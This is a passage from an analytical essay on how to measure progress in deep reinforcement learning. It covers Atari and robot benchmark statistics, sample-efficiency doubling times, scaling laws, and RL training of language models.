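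Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, tested a similar version of Rainbow, called OTRainbow, and found no clear winner between it and SimPLe. OTRainbow trained in under 24 hours, whereas SimPLe took more than three weeks. Part of SimPLe's apparent advantage had come from training more on the data it had, which Rainbow could also do by replaying its stored experience. The results don't show that learned models are useless, and EfficientZero, which used one for search, later did far better than either agent.

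Another test used a method much simpler than any of the established ones. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained policies with no hidden layers, so each joint's action is a weighted sum of the robot's observations. On Hopper, this takes only 33 weights (11 observations for each of 3 joints). Their method, which searches by making random changes to the weights, matched the best sample efficiency of the time on the standard simulated robots and needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method.

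This suggests that the standard robots were too easy to show whether deep networks were improving. Mania and colleagues also ran hundreds of seeds and many settings for each robot, which few others could do. They saw the scores vary so much that they doubted the usual estimates of sample efficiency.

### Changing the scoring rule

Atari researchers have used many different scoring rules. A relatively safe one, which follows Machado, Bellemare and colleagues' *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), is to average the scores from the last part of training. That paper is also the usual reference for sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. Without them, Atari games are almost perfectly predictable, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves.

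Some researchers report the highest score an agent reached at any point in training. Suppose an agent's true average is 50 points, but each test is equally likely to give 40 or 60. More than 99.9 percent of the time, the best of ten tests will be 60, so the agent appears 20 percent better than it is.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that two agents on the Atari 100k benchmark had been scored by different rules. The CURL paper reported its agent's best result from ten tests during training, and compared it with a score for van Hasselt and colleagues' retuned Rainbow that was not a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the retuned Rainbow by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published score. Their own runs, which scored both agents the same way, strongly suggested that the retuned Rainbow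 was better.

The reported results for the other agent, SUNRISE, were the best from eight training settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues ran the retuned Rainbow eight times, changing only a dummy setting that had no effect, and also took the best result for each game. Rainbow's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's reported gain.

### Too few runs to tell

Even with a fair scoring rule, a few runs may not be enough for a reliable result. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five agents 100 times per game on Atari 100k, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see how much the results would have varied. The experiment, including some additional runs, took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

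With five runs per game, one agent's lead over the retuned Rainbow in median human-normalized score could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 21 percentage points. The lead of SPR, the agent that SR-SPR and BBF later built on, over the best-known version of DrQ could plausibly have been anywhere from −9 to 18 points. The median would need 50 to 100 runs per game to be reliable.

The median is also biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true median. Suppose an agent always scores 20 in one game and 100 in another, and in a third scores 0 half the time and 80 the other half. Its true averages are 20, 100 and 40, so the true median is 40. With one run per game, the measured median is either 20 or 80, depending on the third game, and averages 50. On Atari 100k, the bias in SPR's median with five runs was about a third of SPR's average lead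 over DrQ.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM instead. Here is an invented example with two runs on each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| D | 300 | 1,050 | 675 |

To get the IQM, put all eight scores in order (0, 10, 20, 60, 70, 90, 300, 1,050), drop the lowest two and the highest two, and average the rest:

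(20 + 60 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60

The mean is 200, mostly because of game D. If the best run in game D had scored 250 instead of 1,050, the mean would fall to 100 and the IQM would still be 60. The median of the four game averages is 57.5, close to the IQM here, but the IQM varies less from one set of runs to the next because it uses half of all the runs, while the median depends on only one or two games.

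A bootstrap interval estimates how much a result might change if researchers repeated the experiment. For each game, the computer randomly picks two of that game's runs, possibly the same one twice, and then recalculates the IQM from all the picks. The method is called "stratified" because it samples each game separately. One sample might be 20 and 20 for A, 10 and 10 for B, 60 and 90 for C, and 1,050 twice for D, which gives an IQM of 47.5. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting IQMs form the interval.

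In this example the interval runs from 37.5 to 80, so a rival agent with an IQM of 70 might not be better. The interval should probably be even wider, because in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, intervals based on three runs were too narrow. About ten runs per game were enough to make them reliable.

The same methods weakened claims on other benchmarks:

- On the DeepMind Control Suite, most of the algorithms they checked did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of these reported gains are spurious.
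- On Atari with 200 million frames, the intervals for DQN with the Adam optimizer and for an agent with distributional learning overlapped considerably, although researchers had considered distributional learning a large improvement.
- On Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, a run of the newer method often had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating a run of the older one on a random game.

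A 60 percent chance of winning on one game can reflect a real but small improvement. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal. The proper test is an interval for the difference between them. For instance, SPR's lead over the retuned Rainbow was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more.

### Gains that are too large to be luck

The strongest reply to these studies is that later agents improved by much more than the errors the studies found. EfficientZero's median score on Atari 100k was 95 points above SimPLe's. EfficientZero had only three runs per game, but Agarwal and colleagues measured an uncertainty of only around 10 points in either direction in five-run comparisons. BBF's lead over SR-SPR was also large, and BBF did well on games its developers had not used for tuning.

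Some gains also come with code that others can run. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, describe a version of Rainbow that comes close to the original's median score with 20 times less data. It trains in 7.5 hours on one GPU, and they published the full code and the trained agents. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the original Rainbow scores came from a single run per game without sticky actions, which makes them an imperfect baseline, but bad luck in those runs is unlikely to explain a factor of 20.

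Stockfish's developers can measure a gain of a few Elo points because they can play tens of thousands of ten-second games. In reinforcement learning, each data point requires a whole training run, and a full Atari test can take more than 1,000 GPU-days. Researchers can therefore seldom detect improvements of 5 or 10 percent, though many such improvements could add up to a large one.

### Recent practice and the cost of tuning

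Some recent papers follow Agarwal and colleagues' advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, reports IQMs with stratified bootstrap intervals. Several of the 2026 Atari papers also report the IQM. These few examples don't show that the whole field has changed, and researchers are still working on the problem, as in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

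Better statistics do not solve the problem of choosing what to compare, because an agent's lead can be measured precisely even when its rival is weak. This problem also affects the two Atari 100k records claimed in 2026.

Tuning also takes many environment steps, which sample-efficiency figures leave out. If SimPLe's developers tried every combination of the three Rainbow settings, they trained 60 agents on Pong for up to a million steps each. That is as many as 60 million steps, or 600 times the benchmark's limit of 100,000.

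A thorough search on the whole benchmark would also take a lot of compute. Trying 20 settings with three runs on each of the 26 games means 1,560 runs. Agarwal and colleagues needed three to five hours per run on a P100, an older data-centre GPU, so the search would take 195 to 325 GPU-days. The final test, with five runs per game, would take only 16 to 27 GPU-days.

This matters most for real robots. If a robot can learn to walk in 20 minutes but finding good settings takes 20 attempts, a new robot needs nearly seven hours of practice. Agarwal and colleagues mention a proposal to test only complete algorithms, which need no tuning. Its proponents recommend 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task, which is practical only for small problems.

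### Which biases inflate progress, and which hide it?

Reporting the best score, tuning only the new method, and developing it on the games used for the final test all make progress look faster than it is. Luck does too, though less obviously. Suppose ten groups each test a method that is no better than the existing one, and chance gives their results a standard deviation of about 10 points. On average, the best of the ten results will be about 15 points too high, and the group that got it is the most likely to publish.

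The next group then has to beat that lucky score. If its method is 10 points better than the others, it will on average score 5 points below the record, and the group may abandon a real improvement.

The median and the IQM can also hide progress in an agent's weakest games, which the optimality gap is better at detecting.

Retuned baselines can also hide progress. The Rainbow agent that matched SimPLe used a 2017 algorithm with 2019 settings, and the new settings themselves improved sample efficiency. Comparing a new agent with this version leaves out what researchers had learned since 2017 about training Rainbow, although comparing it with the 2017 version exaggerates the value of the agent's new ideas.

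## How fast has the practice needed for a fixed score fallen?

In the most systematic study, which covers Atari games and simulated robots up to August 2020, Dorner found that the practice needed for a given score halved every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task and the score. Later comparisons between individual agents mostly fall in the same range, though they also suggest that progress has slowed since 2021. The agents that need the least practice now use more compute than older agents did.

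### Reading a trend from published curves

Dorner fixes a score and counts the samples each agent needs to reach it. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) proposes dividing the score by the number of frames instead, but the result depends heavily on when training stops. In one run, Rainbow reached a median score of 79 percent after 7 million frames and 223 percent after 200 million, which is about 11 percentage points per million frames at the earlier point and 1 at the later.

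Dorner worked only from published training curves, which plot score against practice, and noted where each one first reached a target score. For Atari, the targets were the median scores of four older agents on 57 games: DQN, Double DQN, Dueling DQN, and C51, which introduced distributional learning. To find papers, he looked through the top Google Scholar results citing each benchmark and then followed their references until he found nothing new.

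For each paper's publication date, he recorded the fewest samples any agent had needed by then, and fitted an exponential curve to these points. A paper that didn't beat the record still added a point at the old level, so periods without progress slowed the fitted trend.

The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on which points are fitted. Suppose one agent needs 200 million frames, another needs 100 million six months later, and agents published 12, 24 and 36 months after the first also need 100 million. A fit to the first two points gives a doubling time of 6 months, while a fit to all five gives 54 months.

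### From 4 to 24 months

The table gives the doubling times from the fits that include every paper:

| Benchmark | Targets | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | 4 | 10 to 18 months | 13 months |
| Robot control from states | 10 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months |
| Robot control from images | 12 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months |

The figures for learning from images are the least reliable, because that record began only in 2018.

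On all five robots in the state-based tasks, efficiency improved faster at the higher of the two target scores. For Hopper, the doubling time was 24 months at 1,000 points and 8 months at 3,000. Atari showed roughly the opposite pattern, with about 11 months for DQN's score and 18 for C51's, but the C51 estimate is very fragile. Dorner also fitted only the papers that set a new record, and fitted the record as a continuous line up to two different end dates:

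| Target score | Every paper | Records only | Continuous, to November 2019 | Continuous, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The record for C51's score changed only once in three years. The records-only fit leaves out the long wait after that change, so it gives an estimate of 1.2 months. The continuous fit includes the wait, so moving the end date by nine months raises its estimate from 26 months to 43. The estimates for DQN's score all lie between 8 and 12 months, so DQN's score is the best target for extending the series.

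### How much came from more practice?

Practice per Atari game rose 450-fold between 2015 and 2020, doubling every seven months. To see how much this raised scores, Dorner compared the best median score at any number of frames with the best at 200 million frames. The first doubled about every 12 months and the second about every 23. He concludes that roughly half of the progress came from extra practice, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute per frame.

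By that split, extra practice alone would have doubled the score about every 25 months. The number of frames doubled about 3.6 times in 25 months, so each doubling of the score took roughly 12 times as much practice. This figure is rough because Dorner had few data points and considered the slopes of both trends uncertain.

### What could bias the trend

Developers tuned the agents behind the published curves for different goals. Early Atari researchers mostly wanted high final scores, while later ones increasingly wanted to use little data. Part of the trend may therefore reflect this change in goals. Dorner notes that retuning alone improved Rainbow's sample efficiency more than tenfold when practice was scarce. He doubts that the effect on the trend was large, because early agents did not use many more samples than his fitted lines imply.

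Published training curves also tend to show lower scores than papers report as final results. The gap was second largest for DQN, which may make the starting point look worse than it was. On the other hand, Dorner had to leave MuZero out of the sample-efficiency fit because no training curve was available, although it reached a median score of 731 percent within 200 million frames.

He chose popular benchmarks, where progress has probably been faster than elsewhere. He also searched more thoroughly for recent papers than for old ones. Missing older papers that set no record matters less, but even those papers affect the slope of his main fit.

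### Extending the series

No later study seems to have repeated Dorner's work with newer agents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) says that few researchers had measured algorithmic progress in machine learning, and cites only Dorner for reinforcement learning. Researchers can still extend Dorner's series by comparing pairs of agents that reached about the same score.

Ye and colleagues say that EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data. DQN appeared in February 2015 and EfficientZero in November 2021, 81 months later:

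200,000,000 frames / 400,000 frames = 500, or about 9 doublings

81 months / 9 doublings = 9 months per doubling

This is slightly faster than Dorner's 10.8 months for the same target, but his figure covers 57 games and EfficientZero's covers only 26. EfficientZero also has a higher median score than DQN but a lower mean score, so whether it matched DQN depends on the statistic.

BBF provides a better test, because its 500-fold saving over DQN held across 55 games. The table adds three other pairs:

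| Score to reach | Older agent | Newer agent | Reduction in practice | Months between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About DQN's final score, 26 games | DQN, 200 million frames | EfficientZero, 400,000 | 500× | 81 | 9 months |
| About DQN's final score, 55 games | DQN, 200 million frames | BBF, 400,000 | 500× | 99 | 11 months |
| Rainbow's score after 80 million frames, 55 games | Rainbow, 80 million | BBF, 4 million | 20× | 67 | 16 months |
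| Human reference in all 57 games | Agent57, 78 billion | MEME, 390 million | 200× | 30 | 4 months |
| 5,000 points on Humanoid | SAC, 945,000 steps | REDQ with learned features, 134,000 | 7× | About 36 | 13 months |

The 500-fold figure for BBF depends on how long DQN trained. Schwarzer and colleagues also say that BBF performs roughly as well after two hours of play as DQN does after 256 hours, about a quarter of DQN's full run. By that comparison, the reduction is about 130-fold and the doubling time is 14 months.

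The four-month figure for MEME is extreme because it depends on Skiing alone. The median saving across games was 35-fold, which gives a doubling time of about six months. Agent57 also wasn't designed to save practice, so there was more room for improvement.

### Why the record is hard to follow after 2023

Recent Atari papers mostly report the score each agent reaches after the same 100,000 actions. A higher score shows that an agent learned more from the same practice, but not how much practice it would have needed to match an older agent.

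Many newer agents also score too low to extend the series. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* lists mean scores for successive world-model agents, which rise from 33 percent for SimPLe to 146 percent for DIAMOND, with the paper's own agent at 134 percent. All are well below DQN's 220 percent.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* describes a 2026 agent that averages the estimates of five BBF-style networks. When both agents made two updates per step, it reached an interquartile mean score of 96%, against 84% for BBF, and it beat BBF in 15 of the 26 games. This is progress at the same budget, but calculating a compute multiplier or doubling time would require a curve showing when the new agent passed BBF's score.

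If no agent had reached DQN's level with fewer than 400,000 frames by October 2026, the record would have gone almost five years without improving. The average doubling time since 2015 would then be 140 months divided by nine doublings, or about 16 months instead of 9. The true doubling time is probably shorter, because some later agents may have passed DQN's level partway through training without anyone reporting it. Dorner asked researchers to report how many samples their agents need to reach scores used in earlier papers, which would show whether this had happened.

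Even a complete record of the practice needed to reach DQN's level would provide little information about the hardest games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* identifies ten games that need hard exploration or long-term planning, on which progress has historically been slow.

### Learning from a single sample

Dorner warned against extending his trends too far. If his trend on the image-based Walker task continued, agents would need about two samples to score 400 points in October 2026 and only one by early 2027, six and a half years after the end of his data in August 2020.

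An agent can't learn to walk from two samples, because each sample shows the result of one action in one position, and an attempt at the task lasts 1,000 steps. Some agents also need a minimum number of samples by design. Dreamer, for example, took 5,000 random steps before it started learning, and the trend fell below 5,000 in 2022.

The trend probably broke down well before it reached that absurd result. It implied that agents would need only about 200 samples to score 400 points by March 2024, but *EfficientZero V2*, published that month, gave its agents 50,000 to 200,000 interactions per task. Those agents may have passed 400 points early in training, but researchers would have little reason to use such large budgets if a few hundred samples were enough.

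The Atari trend lasted longer. Halving DQN's 200 million frames every 10.8 months gives about 350,000 frames in May 2023, close to the 400,000 that BBF used. Extending the trend to October 2026 gives about 25,000 frames, or seven minutes of play. None of the agents above has been shown to match DQN with so little practice.

Progress could continue past the limit for learning from scratch, because an agent that has already learned from other games or recordings could need far less new practice. But a trend for such agents would have to count the earlier data too, or it would unfairly compare them with agents that started from scratch.

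### Did compute fall as well?

At first, the compute needed for a fixed score fell along with the practice needed. The versions of DQN that make up most of Dorner's Atari record used networks of the same size, and Rainbow's saving in compute over DQN was nearly as large as its saving in frames.

Later agents needed less practice because they learned more from each frame. In some games, such as Pong, the retuned Rainbow in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* needed 5 to 10 percent of the usual data. Dorner estimates that it used 32 times as much compute per sample, so its total compute would have risen by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2.

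BBF went much further in the same direction. By the operation counts given earlier for Atari, it used about six times as much compute as DQN to reach a similar score. Compared with Rainbow, it would have needed about one-seventeenth as many frames but over 100 times as much compute. The comparison is rough because it combines different sets of games and mixes operation counts with training times, but BBF clearly needed fewer frames and more compute.

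The 2026 ensemble agent continues the pattern, using about eight times as many GPU-hours as BBF for its 12-point gain. In Schwarzer and colleagues' runs, BBF scored 105 percent when it made eight updates per step instead of two. That takes about four times as many updates, so training BBF more may give the same improvement with less compute.

So far, too few papers report the figures needed to fit a compute trend like Dorner's sample trend. *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have rigorously evaluated few deep reinforcement learning algorithms for their use of time or memory.

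## Does progress in reinforcement learning resemble progress in supervised learning?

Few studies record how much compute reinforcement learning agents use, so forecasters are tempted to borrow figures from supervised learning, which is better measured. Supervised programs learn from ready-made examples, and so do language models during pretraining, when they predict the next word of existing text.

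Applying findings from one field to the other makes sense only if the two progress alike. In both, efficiency would have to improve at a similar and fairly steady rate, small experiments would have to predict the results of large ones, and most gains would have to come from general ideas instead of tricks for one task. The two fields are most alike in how well small experiments predict large ones. Their rates of efficiency improvement also look similar, but they mostly measure savings in different resources.

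### Similar rates, different resources

Hernandez and Brown compared how much training compute older and newer systems needed for the same result:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Reduction in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44× | 16 months |
| Image classification, higher accuracy | ResNet | EfficientNet | 10× | 17 months |
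| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI's Rerun | 5× | 25 days |

They warn that the Go and Dota 2 figures cover short periods and mostly reflect one group's work, so they aren't comparable to the rates for image classification. The Go calculation may also mix two different training runs, and most of the Dota 2 saving probably came from knowing the final design at the start.

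*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Dorner's doubling times for Atari and simulated robots run from 4 to 24 months, so the two fields seem to improve at about the same speed.

But Dorner measured practice, while the others measured compute, and the two can move in opposite directions. In Hernandez and Brown's figures, AlexNet went through its training images 90 times, while EfficientNet matched its accuracy after 4 passes that each took half as much compute. On Atari, by contrast, repetition increased. BBF needed 500 times fewer frames than DQN but about six times as much compute, partly because it learned from each step far more often.

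Early progress on Atari reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of play. Rainbow matched DQN's performance 32 months later with less than a twentieth of the compute, which means efficiency doubled about every 7 months. That is as fast as the estimate for language models, but it comes from only one pair of agents.

Progress has also looked less steady in reinforcement learning. Over seven years, five systems in turn set new records for reaching AlexNet's accuracy efficiently, and most researchers found the trend surprisingly regular. In Dorner's data, the record for one Atari target changed only once in three years. The benchmarks may explain some of this difference. Hernandez and Brown also report that commercial software for optimisation problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They think the trend was smooth partly because the benchmark combined 1,892 problems of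 varying difficulty. Atari has at most 57 games, and a single one, Skiing, determined MEME's 200-fold saving over Agent57.

### Can small runs predict large ones?

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. In language modelling, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Before training a large model, developers can therefore estimate how well it will do and how large to make it.

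Jones found similar regularity in Hex. Strength rose without sudden jumps, and the compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each increase in board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that the same result holds in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two numbers wins two-thirds of the time.

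In Hex, a tenfold increase in training made up for about a fifteenfold reduction in search. This surprised Jones because search seems to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. He also says that the smooth results may be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar laws for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. If these laws held for Go, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training budget by using networks up to 100 times larger. This is a long extrapolation because Go is a far bigger game, and larger networks need more compute during play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains why these results look like the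 laws for language models. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a fixed gain in Elo per tenfold increase in compute means playing strength follows a power law in compute.

An agent's performance is harder to predict in games with a score. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns a point for each enemy it destroys and ten points for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20, so its score can jump while its skill grows slowly.

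Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any network in a family can reach that score. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10¹⁵ operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. With this measure, results in several Procgen games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a digit-labelling task all fitted the same kind of formula:

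I^(−β) = (N₀ / N)^a + (E₀ / E)^b

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of network parameters and E is the number of interactions with the environment. The other values are constants fitted to each task. The first term dominates when the network is too small, so more interactions barely help, and the second dominates when there are too few interactions, so a larger network barely helps. The law for language models has essentially the same form.

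The formula also gives the best network size for a given compute budget. In these tasks, the best network was 2.5 to 6.3 times larger for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 3.2 times in the most careful study of language models. But for the same budget, the best network was usually much smaller than a language model's, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

Hilton and colleagues suspect this is because rewards in games arrive long after the actions that earned them. They tested the idea on digit labelling, where they could control how many later rewards the agent credited to each action. The amount of practice the agent needed rose roughly linearly with that number.

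Intrinsic performance can't predict scores that no agent has reached, because it is defined using the compute that agents needed to reach each score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by turning a single-player game into a tournament. Two agents play the same level, the higher score wins, and each agent gets an Elo rating from the results.

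The Google DeepMind researchers fitted their laws to StarPilot and Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration, using up to 10¹⁷ operations. With ten times more compute, the predicted ratings were off by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points in expected score. With 100 times more, both agents finished about 80 Elo points below the prediction. Predictions of the average score were much worse, especially in Craftax. So even where scaling was predictable, the accuracy of the predictions depended on the measure used, and the errors grew as the predictions went further beyond the fitted range.

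The largest Craftax run scored 54.0 percent, compared with the previous best published result of 20.6 percent, but it used 135 billion frames to the earlier agent's 4 billion. The record shows that a large run was planned successfully, but it is little evidence of whether the method is more efficient.

### Why larger networks used to make agents worse

Supervised learning has benefited from larger networks for years, but value-based agents, such as those that use Q-learning, often got worse or failed to learn when researchers enlarged their networks. The problem arises because Q-learning trains a network partly on its own estimates.

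*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) studied how this works on simulated robots. A small network has to use the same internal features for many situations, so when it learns a better value for one situation, its estimates for others change too. Those changed estimates become the next training targets. Using more examples in each update makes this worse, because the network fits the poor targets more precisely.

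To test whether the targets were the cause, Fu and colleagues trained an extra network that only copied the targets and had no influence on the agent. When a small network had produced the targets, the extra network made large errors on new data however big it was. When a large network had produced them, even smaller copies did well. Large networks can therefore help value-based agents by producing better targets.

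Larger networks couldn't provide that benefit until researchers had made training stable. Methods such as BRO and SimbaV2 did this with normalization and residual connections, and distributional learning also helped. Some earlier attempts may have failed because they kept the settings used for smaller networks, since the best batch size varied about 40-fold between network sizes. Using one-eighth to one-sixteenth of the best batch size increased the amount of practice needed by about half.

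### The agent makes its own data

Because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, it can trade practice against updates. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, found that on simulated robots, the practice needed to reach a fixed score follows

practice = minimum + (c / σ)^k

Here σ is the replay ratio, and the minimum, c and k are constants for each task and score. Suppose the minimum is 100,000 steps, c is 200,000 and k is 1. With one update per step, the agent needs 300,000 steps and 300,000 updates. With eight updates per step, it needs 125,000 steps and 1,000,000 updates, which is fewer than half as many steps but over three times as many updates. However many updates it makes, it still needs at least 100,000 steps.

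This curve makes it harder to tell whether a gain in sample efficiency reflects a better algorithm. A new agent that needs half the practice but makes eight times as many updates may only have moved along an older method's curve. BBF is stronger evidence of progress because it beat its predecessor, SR-SPR, by about the same margin at every replay ratio.

In supervised learning, the best learning rate depends on the batch size (the number of examples used in each update), but Rybkin and colleagues found almost no relation between the two in reinforcement learning. Instead, both the learning rate and the batch size had to fall as the replay ratio rose, because training repeatedly on the same data causes the problems that BBF's resets address.

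Fu and colleagues extended the formula to include network size. Using a larger budget only for extra updates took 26 percent more practice than the best split between updates and network size, and using it only for a larger network took 11 percent more. Their predictions of the practice needed were off by an average of 10 percent within the fitted range and 18 percent beyond it. The predictions are useful, but the constants have to be measured again for each task, and every task involved a simulated robot.

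### General ideas and narrow benchmarks

Hernandez and Brown credit most of the 44-fold gain in image classification to ideas that apply to many tasks, including normalization, shortcuts between layers and better-chosen network sizes, but they have no controlled test that separates the effect of each. Several of these ideas later helped reinforcement learning. Shortcuts added over 600 Elo points in the AlphaGo Zero experiments, and normalization was central to the recent robot agents. Leela's move to transformers also brought a design from language modelling into chess.

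Other gains apply to only one game or a few, such as those from KataGo's Go-specific inputs or Stockfish's efficiently updatable network. General and narrow gains are hard to tell apart when researchers tune and test agents on the same small set of games. Existing tests on new games are fairly encouraging, since BBF kept its advantage on games its developers had not used to develop it. The evidence from image classification has a similar weakness, since Hernandez and Brown measured only popular tasks on which progress was already obvious.

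### How much does extra research effort buy?

A field where research effort is less productive could still improve as fast as another if it had many more researchers. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that did their own research might improve faster and faster without extra hardware.

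For Stockfish, it estimates an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so doubling the effort makes the engine about 1.8 times as efficient. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, which includes 1. This estimate has the best data, because the project records both the Elo gain from each change and the number of tests it runs. But the tests use a lot of compute, so their number reflects more than programmers' work.

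The median estimates for reinforcement learning and image recognition are both above 1, but neither is statistically distinguishable from 1. Each relies on a single growth rate (Dorner's, for reinforcement learning) and a count of people who published relevant papers. Dorner's rate measures practice, while the image recognition rate measures training compute. These estimates can't show whether progress is harder in one field than in the other.

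*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models all fall on both sides of 1, and attributes this to poor data on inputs and outputs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expresses more confidence that AI software improves faster than research effort grows. Epoch AI cautions that software may have improved quickly only because hardware was improving too.

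### Reinforcement learning for language models

Since 2024, the largest new use of reinforcement learning has been in training language models. After pretraining, the model tries to solve mathematics or programming problems and earns a reward for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on this stage for its model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3.

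Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how results on mathematics problems improve with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute the model needs to make half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent, M is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. It reaches 40 percent after 5,000 GPU-hours, 50 percent after 15,000 and 56 percent after 45,000.

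The curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run predicted the second half. That is strong evidence that this method is stable, but it extends the fit by only one doubling of compute. Zheng and colleagues tested a range of up to 100-fold on much smaller agents.

Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The compute multiplier is undefined for scores between those two, because the less precise method would not reach them with any amount of compute. A change that kept the GPUs busier hardly affected the ceiling but reduced the compute needed to reach it, which is algorithmic progress in the usual sense.

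Such large effects from simple changes are evidence that efficiency can still improve quickly. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a method, ScaleRL, that beat four widely used methods from the same year. But they chose the settings for the comparison, and most of the work used one model of 8 billion parameters on one kind of problem. Several popular techniques made little difference to the performance ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a ranking based on small budgets can be wrong for larger ones.

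The size of the pretrained model matters too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models generally learned more from the same compute, although the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one early on. A later system may therefore learn faster because it started from a better model, even if its reinforcement learning method is the same. These fits compare methods available at about the same time, so they don't give a doubling time to compare with the older ones.

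### Pretraining changes what counts as practice

Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network of the kind they studied would need 18 million interactions to play StarPilot as well as a person does after a few attempts, about 10,000 times as much play as the person needs. For Dota 2, they estimated the gap at 100 to 1,000 times. People start with years of experience seeing and moving, and Hilton and colleagues expected the gap to shrink for agents that had also learned beforehand.

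Pretrained models now play unfamiliar games without first training on millions of frames of each one. These include the games in ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark that gives no instructions. Counting only the moves a model makes in a new game would show an enormous gain in sample efficiency over DQN, but it would leave out the text and other data the model had already learned from. Similarly, counting only the compute used for reinforcement learning would leave out pretraining, which DeepSeek's figures imply took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, more than 96 percent of the total.

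How much of that earlier training to count depends on the purpose, as with Leela's games and Stockfish. A fair test of the learning methods alone would compare agents that started from the same model.

Pretraining may also reduce the need for practice without making practice more useful. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the July results suggest that the models struggle to learn from experience. If so, they do well early because of what they already know, unlike an Atari agent, which does well later, after learning from play.

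### How far does the resemblance go?

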